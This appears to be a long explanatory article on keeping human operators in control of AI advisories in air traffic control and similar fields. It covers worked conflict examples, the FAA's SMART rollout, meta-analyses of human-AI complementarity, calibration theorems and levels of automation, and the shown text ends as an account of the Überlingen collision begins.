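# AI as a teammate: keeping human operators in control of decisions made with AI advice

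## What it means for an AI to advise an operator as a teammate

AI systems now recommend actions to people in air traffic control, medicine, airline dispatch and other work where a mistake can kill. Such a recommendation is an advisory, which the operator may accept, change or reject. The operator is the trained person, such as a controller, pilot or physician, who is responsible for the task and makes the decision. Organizations adopt these systems partly because they hope a person and a machine with different strengths will do better together than either would alone. Many researchers and some regulators describe the arrangement as a team and the AI system as a teammate.

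Operators with the authority to reject an AI's advisory may still lack the time or information to recognize a bad one, so that authority does not guarantee that they actually make the decision. Air traffic control illustrates this well, because a single decision there is small enough to analyze numerically.

### A conflict between two aircraft

En-route controllers handle aircraft in cruise, between the climb from one airport and the descent to the next. Each controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart within a block of airspace called a sector. In most en-route airspace under radar, aircraft must be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict exists when two aircraft are on course to come closer than that.

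The closest point of approach is the smallest distance two aircraft will reach on their present or proposed paths. Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet, each covering eight nautical miles a minute. One is flying east and the other north, so their tracks cross at a right angle. The eastbound aircraft is 64 miles from the crossing and the northbound one is 68. By Pythagoras, after t minutes they are √((64 − 8t)² + (68 − 8t)²) miles apart. That distance is smallest at 8.25 minutes, when the eastbound aircraft is two miles past the crossing and the northbound one is two miles short of it. Their closest point of approach is therefore about 2.8 miles.

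They drop below five miles a little earlier, 7.9 minutes from now, so that is the most time available. The usable time is shorter because the controller has to notice the problem, choose a remedy and say it on a radio frequency she shares with every other aircraft in the sector. The pilot then reads the instruction back and turns the aircraft.

An AI system detects the conflict and proposes that the northbound aircraft turn ten degrees left, so that it passes behind the other. The table gives the closest point of approach for this turn and some alternatives, assuming, for simplicity, that the aircraft turns instantly and holds its new heading.

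| Instruction to the northbound aircraft | Closest approach if given now | If given four minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| No turn | 2.8 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 5° left | 6.9 miles | 4.9 miles |
| 10° left | 11.0 miles | 7.0 miles |
| 5° right | 1.2 miles | 0.7 miles |
| 10° right | 5.3 miles | 1.4 miles |

The controller can accept the advisory and pass the turn to the pilot. She can adjust the turn to five degrees, which is enough if she acts now and makes the airline's detour shorter. Or she can reject the advisory, perhaps because there is a thunderstorm to the left, and have one of the aircraft climb 1,000 feet instead. Adjusting and rejecting are both overrides. The table also shows how delay narrows her choices. Four minutes later, the five-degree turn no longer works, and a ten-degree turn to the right, which was only just legal before, has become dangerous.

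In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) put a similar case to eight licensed controllers from four countries. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then varied the controller's reaction to this advisory. In one variant, she agrees because it matches her own assessment. In another, she modifies it slightly to suit the traffic flow. In a third, she disagrees because she thinks a turn alone would do, and in another she wonders whether the solution will disrupt the neighboring sector. None of these reactions requires the AI system to have made an error, and a controller may have good reason to override an advisory that would have kept the aircraft safely apart.

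### Deciding, and only pressing "accept"

An operator is in the loop when she understands the situation and makes each decision before it takes effect, with the time and means to decide otherwise. The alternative is to supervise from outside the loop, where the system acts and a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. In the example, the software would send the ten-degree turn straight to the cockpit by data link while the controller watched a list of outgoing instructions and canceled any she disliked. This may suit some tasks, but it changes her job from making frequent choices to catching rare errors in the software's choices.

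A controller can also be formally in the loop without actually controlling the decision. Suppose, in the example of the two aircraft, that stale speed data lead the system to predict that the northbound aircraft will reach the crossing first. It proposes a turn of five degrees right, to pass in front, and the display shows a comfortable miss distance. The controller is handling fourteen other aircraft and a pilot's question about turbulence, and every advisory she has seen this week was sound, so she presses "accept" and reads out the turn. The aircraft will now pass 1.2 miles apart at their closest, less than half the distance they would have had if she had done nothing.

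When an operator accepts an advisory without looking at it, the log will record a human decision. But she would have pressed the same button for a left turn or a right one, so her press added nothing to the system's decision. A useful test of whether she was in the loop is whether she would have acted differently had the advisory been wrong. By that test, she was also outside the loop when the advisories she accepted without looking were sound, although nothing happened to reveal it.

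The other parts of the definition can fail even when she understands the advice. If the advisory appears six minutes into the example, she may see at once that a five-degree turn would have been better, but it is too late for that. Even ten degrees left now gives almost exactly five miles, without allowing for the seconds it takes the pilot to answer and the aircraft to bank. Or she may have the time but lack the means, if the screen offers only "accept" and "dismiss" and she must build any alternative by hand on another display.

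How quickly a controller accepts an advisory does not, by itself, show whether she is fully in the loop. A controller who had already spotted the conflict and planned a left turn can accept the advisory within a second, just as quickly as a colleague who never looked at the conflict.

### What "teammate" adds to "tool"

A conflict detector that flashes when two tracks converge is a tool in the ordinary sense. The case for calling automation a teammate goes back at least to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), which sets out what automation would need in order to work with people as a colleague does. The paper starts with how people coordinate. When they take on a joint task, they enter what it calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue a common goal and keep the coordination from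 breaking down. They must be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need enough shared knowledge to understand each other's signals. Most of the ten challenges concern how a machine could do its part in this coordination.

For the two aircraft, a shared goal means that the system's scoring of solutions includes what the controller cares about. If the software minimizes extra distance flown and gives no weight to the next sector, it will keep proposing turns that she has to undo. She can predict the system if similar conflicts produce similar advisories. If it nearly always sends the later aircraft behind, a proposal to send it in front will strike her as odd. It is harder for the system to predict her. It would need some model of what she is about to do, or it will propose a turn for an aircraft she is already directing to climb.

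In two-way communication, the system reports problems as well as recommendations, and the operator can send information back. A system that has lost good speed data on one aircraft should alert the controller, as a colleague would, and stop offering confident solutions. Fennedy and colleagues envisage controllers explaining why they accepted one advisory and rejected another, so that the system can learn from their answers. If the system is also open to redirection, a controller can tell it "not left, there is weather there" and get a new proposal that respects the constraint. If she could only obey or ignore the system, she would have to solve the problem again from the beginning whenever she rejected its advice.

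Klein and colleagues also included two challenges that designers easily overlook. A good team player helps to manage attention and does not interrupt at a bad moment. It also limits the effort of coordinating, which the operator could otherwise spend on the traffic. They offered the list as a guide for design and a warning about how technology disrupts coordination. People can call a system a teammate even if it meets none of the ten challenges.

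### The dispute over the word

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has worked on user interfaces since the 1970s, thinks designers should drop the word "teammate". In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that only people and organizations, not computers, can be held legally and morally responsible for harm. If the two aircraft pass 1.2 miles apart, investigators will want to know who supplied the stale data, who approved the system and what the controller could have seen. Calling it a team error leaves those questions unanswered and lets a manufacturer or an employer treat the software as a colleague who made a mistake. Shneiderman also argues that designers who imitate a human partner may neglect what computers can do that people can't, such as searching thousands of possible trajectories at once. He wants them to build powerful tools that stay visibly under human control.

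The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, defended the term "teaming" in *Human-AI Teaming* (2021). Human teams usually have leaders, and their members differ in skill and authority, so treating an AI system as part of a team does not make it the operator's equal. The committee held that people should remain in charge. On this view, the idea of a team draws attention to how the person and the AI system work together. A designer who thinks of the system only as a tool may test whether its advice is accurate but never ask whether the operator can anticipate or correct it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which grades AI systems by how much they do without a person, also calls its middle grade "human-AI teaming".

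The two sides want similar systems. Shneiderman's visible, controllable tool would pass several of Klein and colleagues' tests, especially the test of whether people can redirect it. They disagree about whether the word "teammate" leads designers to study coordination, and whether it leads operators and managers to assign software a responsibility it cannot bear. Both effects are plausible and could occur in the same organization. The safest course seems to be to keep the list of behaviors and settle responsibility separately, by naming the person who decides and the people who answer for the system. Calling the software a tool does not settle responsibility either, as a current deployment in the United States shows.

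### From airline dispatch to national airspace

The deployment grew out of software for airlines. A dispatcher plans an airline flight from the ground and, under US rules, shares responsibility for it with the captain. Since 2021, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used Flyways AI, made by the startup Air Space Intelligence. It combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will develop during a flight, and suggests more efficient routes. The dispatcher looks at the options and picks one. The airline estimates that using the software saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, according to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). Delta and United have since become customers.

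Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, told Rose that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that Flyways was a decision aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". He said they came round fairly quickly once they saw results. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes Flyways, attributed the difficulty to habit, since people who had worked from static displays for ten or twenty years now had to decide from a prediction. Both have a stake in the software's success, and the dispatchers might describe the change differently. Their acceptance of the software also does not show how carefully they check the routes they accept.

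In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, chose the same company to build a national planning system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The system uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity, and then recommends changes to schedules and routes. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short FAA fact sheet, describes it as a "planning layer" that identifies "conflicts" early. These are mostly clashes in the plan, such as too many flights due in one place at one time, rather than two aircraft minutes from losing separation.

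SMART's time scale is therefore much longer than eight minutes. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff can consider changes hours or days ahead, and the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), mentions weeks and even months. SMART does not control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for separation. In the worked conflict, SMART would have helped that morning, when a different departure time might have kept the two aircraft from meeting.

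The FAA began limited use of its SMART air traffic tool around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route centers on 10 November. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. However, *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that controllers themselves can "heed or ignore" the recommendations.

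If a manager accepts a recommended reroute and a controller then receives the traffic, the manager is the operator for that advisory. The controller still decides how to keep the aircraft apart, but she had no say in the reroute. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after facility leadership has accepted it, and how the FAA records such overrides. They also wrote that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and they asked for a pause.

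The FAA went ahead with the national expansion on day 50, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the agency's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The announcement reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day. The figures cover only rerouted flights, so they do not show how many recommendations the staff rejected or whether they were right to reject them.

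Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because, it said, the system does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported another letter, in which 24 House Democrats asked for proof that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They also asked what would keep traffic moving if the software failed, and requested a reply by 30 November.

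## Deciding whether the operator and the AI together will beat either alone

The lawmakers who asked the FAA for proof that it had validated SMART wanted to know whether the software works. An organization that plans to give its staff AI advice also needs to know whether people using the advice will decide better than the AI would by itself, which can't be learned from testing the software alone. If the operator and the AI perform better together than either does alone, they achieve complementarity, which some researchers call synergy. Performing better than the unaided operator is an easier standard, which an operator with a good enough AI could meet by accepting all its advice.

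### The argument from complementary strengths

The idea that people and machines should each do what they do best has a long history in air traffic control. In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which listed the strengths of each. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgment. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

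Some abilities have since changed sides. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, credit AI with recognizing patterns in large datasets, and leave people contextual understanding, intuition and ethical reasoning. Today's version of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The AI handles more data, and more constraints at once, than the operator can.
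2. The operator has context and experience that the AI lacks.
3. Each will therefore get some cases right that the other gets wrong.
4. So the two together will get more cases right than either would alone.

The first three statements can all be true while the fourth is false. They show only that a better set of decisions is possible. To make those decisions, someone must know whether to follow the operator or the AI whenever they disagree, and the argument lacks that premise.

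Fitts's list was a guide to dividing up work, so his team didn't need a way to choose between two answers to the same question. If a computer tracks the aircraft and a controller chooses the turn, each does a different task. An advisory system usually does the controller's whole task as well, which gives her a second answer to compare with her own. In the crossing example, the AI proposes a turn ten degrees left and she prefers a climb. Her knowledge of the weather improves the result only if she can tell that it outweighs what the AI has taken into account in this case.

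### How many errors the operator has to catch

The missing premise is hard to satisfy, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each case has one right answer and one wrong answer. The operator is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 90%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to err whether she is right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 76.5% | 8.5% |
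| Operator wrong | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The operator and the AI disagree in 22% of cases. If the operator always knew which answer to follow, the pair would be right 98.5% of the time. If she tossed a coin at each disagreement, they would be right 87.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

Compared with accepting every advisory, she gains whenever she catches an AI error and loses whenever she overrides good advice. Let c be the share of the 8.5% that she catches and w the share of the 13.5% that she wrongly overrides. The pair beats the AI only if 8.5c is greater than 13.5w, so c must be more than about 1.6 times w. An operator who wrongly overrides 30% of the good advice in these disagreements must catch 48% of the errors, while one who wrongly overrides 10% needs to catch 16%.

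If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, only the AI is right in 14.85% of cases and only the operator is right in 0.85%. If she overrides the AI in more than 5.7% of the cases where only it is right, the pair does worse than the AI alone, even if she corrects it in every case where only she is right. At 10%, the pair can be right at most 98.4% of the time. That is far better than her own 85%, but her overrides have brought accuracy below the AI's 99%.

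Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the same condition holds without assuming that errors are independent. If the AI is more accurate than the operator, and she keeps any answer they share, the pair beats the AI exactly when she corrects the AI's errors more often than she wrongly overrides its good advisories.

### What the experiments found

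*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07).

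Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = -0.27). It did better in creation tasks, such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Advisory systems involve decision tasks. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with an advisory system.

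Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = -0.54). One set of experiments shows this contrast across tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

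Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be so, but data that Campagner and colleagues collected from seven clinical studies suggest that part of the pattern can arise without any difference in that judgment. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The clinicians and the AI together beat either alone in the three studies where the clinicians were stronger, but in none of the four where the AI was stronger.

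The paper attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Judging by the counts, though, the clinicians in those four studies did worse than the AI because of underreliance, meaning they rejected correct advice. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they still ended with the wrong answer in 59% to 84% of cases. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they ended with the right answer 85% to 91% of the time.

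In two tasks from a single large study of endoscopy, physicians rejected about 66% of the good advice that contradicted them. For inflammatory lesions, the AI was slightly stronger than the physicians (81% against 78%), and the final decisions reached 80%, below the AI alone. For ulcerative colitis, the physicians were slightly stronger than the AI (83% against 80%), and the final decisions reached 84%, above both. The physicians trusted their own judgment to much the same degree in both tasks, but working with the AI beat either alone only for ulcerative colitis. The AI in both tasks was simulated, so these figures are better evidence about the physicians' habits than about what a real system would achieve.

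### Whether people had a chance to learn

People may also have done badly because the experiments gave them no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

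When participants got feedback, the human and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.12); without feedback, they did worse (g = -0.17). The gap was much larger in studies where the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without), but the 0.30 rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways. The reanalysis weakens the claim that people cannot learn when to follow the AI and when to follow their own judgment, but it does not establish that they can learn this.

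A controller who turns the northbound aircraft five degrees sees it pass safely, but she doesn't see what would have happened if she had turned it ten degrees, as the AI advised. To give her useful feedback, someone would have to replay such cases and show her both outcomes.

### Results with newer models

Stronger AI has not made complementarity the normal result. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.35, from 54 experiments). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to g = -0.20.

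*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A rule that chose between the two answers by their stated confidence scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in choosing between the answers.

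*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. The study used 3,957 items related to the oversight of AI systems and took the most common answer of three online raters as the human answer. The human answers were right on 62.5% of items, and those of the AI, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items the human answer was right and the AI's was wrong, so choosing the right source every time would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best selection rule for each combination did slightly worse, on average, than the better source alone.

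Advice also changed which items the raters got right. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they first saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, that fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy on the items Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only that would not have revealed that they caught far fewer of the AI's errors.

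Both studies relied on crowd workers and chose tasks that the AI often failed, so we can't use either to predict what a licensed controller would do with a system built for her sector. She would know much more than a crowd worker, and the system would presumably be right more than 65% of the time. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), however, people who decided how much stock to order with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. All of them also had recommendations from a conventional optimization program.

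### Why confidence does not settle whom to follow

When an operator and an AI disagree, going with whichever is surer is not a safe rule, even if both judge their own reliability perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved this for that rule and every other of its kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each party states a probability of "yes" and is calibrated, meaning that, for example, exactly 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% turn out to be "yes". A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer. Peng and colleagues require only that the rule never be less accurate than the worse of the two parties. With one exception, only rules that always follow the same party meet this requirement.

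In an invented example of how things go wrong, a controller and an AI each estimate the chance that the two aircraft in each of 150 pairs will come closer than five miles to each other.

| Pairs of aircraft | Controller's estimate | AI's estimate | Actual conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |

The controller and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives 90% to a hundred pairs, of which 90 are conflicts, and 20% to fifty pairs, of which ten are. Working alone, each would be right about 130 of the 150. When they disagree, the rule sides with the more confident party, which is the one that says 90%, so it calls all twenty disputed pairs conflicts and is wrong about every one. It gets only 120 right, fewer than either party alone. The controller's 90% is accurate across her hundred pairs but badly wrong for the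 ten where the AI disagrees with her, and she cannot discover this from her own record. Siding with the less confident party would work well here, but by the theorem there are other cases where that rule also does worse than both.

The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because it is then never wrong and always safe to follow. Only one arrangement therefore has a guarantee, in which one party decides every case unless the other is certain. Peng and colleagues mention line calls in tennis, where officials leave the decision to a machine that can be sure. For the two aircraft, the AI might choose the turn unless the controller knows it will not work, because the pilot has just told her that he cannot go left. Being 95% sure would not be enough. People also sometimes feel certain when they should not, which removes the guarantee, so the arrangement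 suits overrides that rest on a fact someone could check.

The theorem shows that confidence alone cannot guarantee complementarity, though it does not rule it out. A group of judges can reliably beat its members if they judge independently, or if someone has learned from past cases how their errors are related. Nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm judge independently, so Peng and colleagues put more hope in learning from past cases. That requires recording, for each case, what the operator thought, what the AI advised and what turned out to be right.

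### Accuracy gaps and shared errors

Another assumption in the 85/90 example was that the operator and the AI make errors independently. Whether or not they do, the share of cases that only the AI gets right exceeds the share that only the operator gets right by the difference in their accuracy, which is five points in that example. The catch rate she needs is therefore her wrong-override rate multiplied by 1 + (accuracy gap ÷ share that only she gets right). A wider gap raises the catch rate she needs, and so do shared errors, because they shrink the share that only she gets right.

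If she is also wrong in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 15% of them, the share of all cases where only she is right falls from 8.5% to 5%. The multiplier rises from 1.6 to 2, and choosing perfectly between her answer and the AI's would give 95% accuracy instead of 98.5%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured both effects. They asked 145 people and five image-recognition networks to label 4,800 distorted photographs, and combined their answers statistically. The correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and a network, but around 0.7 for two people or two networks. This lower correlation makes it useful to combine a person with a network, but only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy. With correlations close to these, the paper's formula predicts that one of each will do better than two people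 or two networks only if the network's skill at picking out the right label is between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's.

That was their standard for complementarity, which is different from beating the better of one person and one AI. Their combination also came from a statistical model trained on cases with known answers, and an operator with eight minutes and fourteen other aircraft doesn't have that help.

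*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an operator who weighs the AI's information perfectly, allowing for its overlap with what she already knows, always does at least as well as she would without it. She can do this only if she knows how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that even if she doesn't know, a cautious rule guarantees that she gains from the AI, provided it is at least somewhat informative and tends to err in the opposite direction to her. If their errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and her own judgment poor enough, to make up for the overlap. When Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models, the errors tended to go the same way. Telling the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the overlap but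 did not reliably remove it.

An AI trained to copy controllers' past solutions will give advice that looks familiar, so controllers may accept it more readily. But it will also tend to repeat their mistakes in the cases where they most need different advice.

### A test for designers

A designer can find out fairly early whether an operator and an AI could do better together than either would alone. The first step is to have operators, without advice, and the AI separately solve a set of past cases with known answers. Shi and colleagues call the share of cases that only the people get right the opportunity, and the share that only the AI gets right the risk. The smaller of these two shares is the most the pair could gain over the better party alone.

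Suppose that in 1,000 past conflicts, only the controller was right in 40, only the AI was right in 90, and both were wrong in 20. Both were right in the other 850, so the AI scores 94% by itself, and the pair would score 98% if they always chose the right answer when either had it. If there were only two cases in which the controller was right and the AI was wrong, there would be little point in trying to make the pair more accurate than the AI alone, and the organization would need some other reason to have a person check each advisory.

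With an opportunity of 40 and a risk of 90, controllers must catch errors at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they wrongly override good advice. If they wrongly override 12% of the good advice in these disagreements, for example, they must catch more than 27% of the errors. The designer then has to measure both rates in a trial with the advice on the screen, because the raters in Shi and colleagues' study became much worse at spotting errors once they had seen the AI's answers. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro as saying that organizations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and it recommends randomized comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

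Real conflicts between aircraft rarely have only one right answer. Turning five degrees left, turning ten degrees left and climbing may all be safe. The designer can then score each solution by its results, such as the closest point of approach and the extra distance flown, and check whether the operator's overrides improve that score on average.

If the pair fails the test, more accurate advice may not help, as the example with the 99% AI showed. It may be better to divide the task, as Fitts's team intended. The software could find conflicts and calculate miss distances while the controller chooses the maneuver, or the controller could state her constraints first and the software could search within them. The evidence for dividing the task is thin but encouraging. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain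 was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labor had better results, but the analysis was exploratory and those studies may have differed in other ways.

### Reasons to keep a person that do not rest on accuracy

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should be involved at all if accepting everything from a better AI gives the best results. They set aside ethical and legal considerations, but in safety-critical work these matter a great deal to the answer, as does the harm that different kinds of error can cause.

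An anonymous reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, argued that organizations keep people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, severe failures, which average accuracy does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point in their published paper. In the earlier example, the AI is right 99% of the time and the operator wrongly overrides 30% of its good advice in disagreements, so she cannot make the pair more accurate than the AI. But if an uncaught AI error does twenty times as much harm as a wrong override, she reduces the total harm once she catches a little over 26% of the errors.

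This argument depends on wrong overrides doing little harm. Often they do little, as when a controller orders a longer detour than necessary. But a controller who changes a left turn to a right turn can cause the conflict she is trying to prevent. An organization that keeps a person to prevent rare disasters therefore needs evidence that she catches the errors that cause them and does not introduce equally serious ones.

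Other reasons to keep a human operator would remain even if the AI never made a mistake. Like Shneiderman, Gonzalez and colleagues hold that software cannot bear responsibility for harm. They add that people, unlike software, have the standing to settle conflicts between values. The law may also require a person to decide. Some choices have no correct answer, so they cannot be scored for accuracy. For example, if either of two aircraft could make the detour, someone has to decide which airline's passengers arrive late. When an organization keeps a controller for such decisions, the display should present the choice to her directly. If she is only asked to check the geometry of the turn, she is doing the part of the task that the software probably does better.

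## Deciding who has authority and who answers for the decision

An organization that keeps a controller to make decisions must settle what the software may do without her and whose instruction counts when two sources disagree. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome to an investigator, an employer or a court. An operator with very little authority may still carry most of the responsibility.

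### Four stages that software can take over

Most later schemes build on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages. A designer can automate each of them a little or a lot. For the two aircraft on crossing tracks, the extremes might look like this:

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
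|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The screen shows every track and the controller decides where to look | The software picks out the two tracks that matter |
| Analyzing it | She projects the tracks in her head | The software predicts a miss distance of 2.8 miles |
| Choosing | She thinks of a turn herself | The software selects the turn |
| Acting | She reads the turn out on the radio | The software sends it to the cockpit by data link |

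The paper gives a scale of ten levels for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one, which is the ordinary form of an advisory. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the action before acting. At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts without waiting for her. Afterwards it tells her what it did (level 7), tells her only if she asks (8), tells her only if it decides to (9), or ignores her (10).

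Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on the operator, including workload and awareness, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. By that reasoning, reliable software can gather and analyze much of the information, but designers should be more cautious about letting it choose an action when a bad choice would be dangerous. Later evidence supports this distinction between analyzing and choosing. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed, most of all once it had moved from analyzing information to selecting an action.

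### Acting on consent and acting unless vetoed

At level 5 the system needs the operator's consent, while at level 6 it acts unless she objects in time. Sharkey (2018) makes the same distinction in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*. Some programs choose a target that a human must approve, while others give the human a restricted time to veto the attack.

Requiring the operator's consent and giving her a veto lead to different results when she does nothing. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 turns in a month, of which ten are wrong. The controller is too busy to look at 100 of them, and these are as reliable as the rest, so 99 are good and one is bad. All 100 lapse if the system needs her consent, but go to the cockpit if it acts unless vetoed. The veto arrangement is therefore better unless a bad turn does more than 99 times as much harm as letting a good one lapse. If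 one proposal in twenty were wrong, the break-even figure would be 19.

The harm from letting advice lapse depends mostly on how much time is left. Eight minutes before two aircraft meet, a lapse does little harm, because the conflict stays on the screen and the controller can still solve it herself. Forty seconds before, both aircraft may be lost. Requiring consent therefore suits early advice, and the case for letting the system act without consent gets stronger as time runs out.

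Both arrangements also take time. If the controller has to approve twenty proposals an hour and spends 15 seconds on each, she loses five minutes. A veto saves her those minutes only if she stops checking the proposals, and then she won't catch the bad turns. The veto period delays every action. If it lasts 30 seconds, each of the two aircraft flies four miles before the turn begins.

A shorter veto period reduces the delay but soon becomes too short for the veto to be useful. For military targeting, the policy group ARI proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. It would presume human judgment unreliable in many settings when the gap is shorter. A controller would surely need more than five seconds to check a turn against fourteen other aircraft.

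An operator who must consent to each proposal can still miss errors in the ones she reviews. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had airline pilots fly simulated descents in which some air traffic clearances contained incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry them out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these problems and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. A veto system leaves even less evidence of what the operator thought, because the log shows the same silence whether she agreed with a proposal or never saw it.

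### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying Russian schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew received opposite instructions from two sources. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both and was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Because of maintenance work, his screen showed no conflict warnings and his main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

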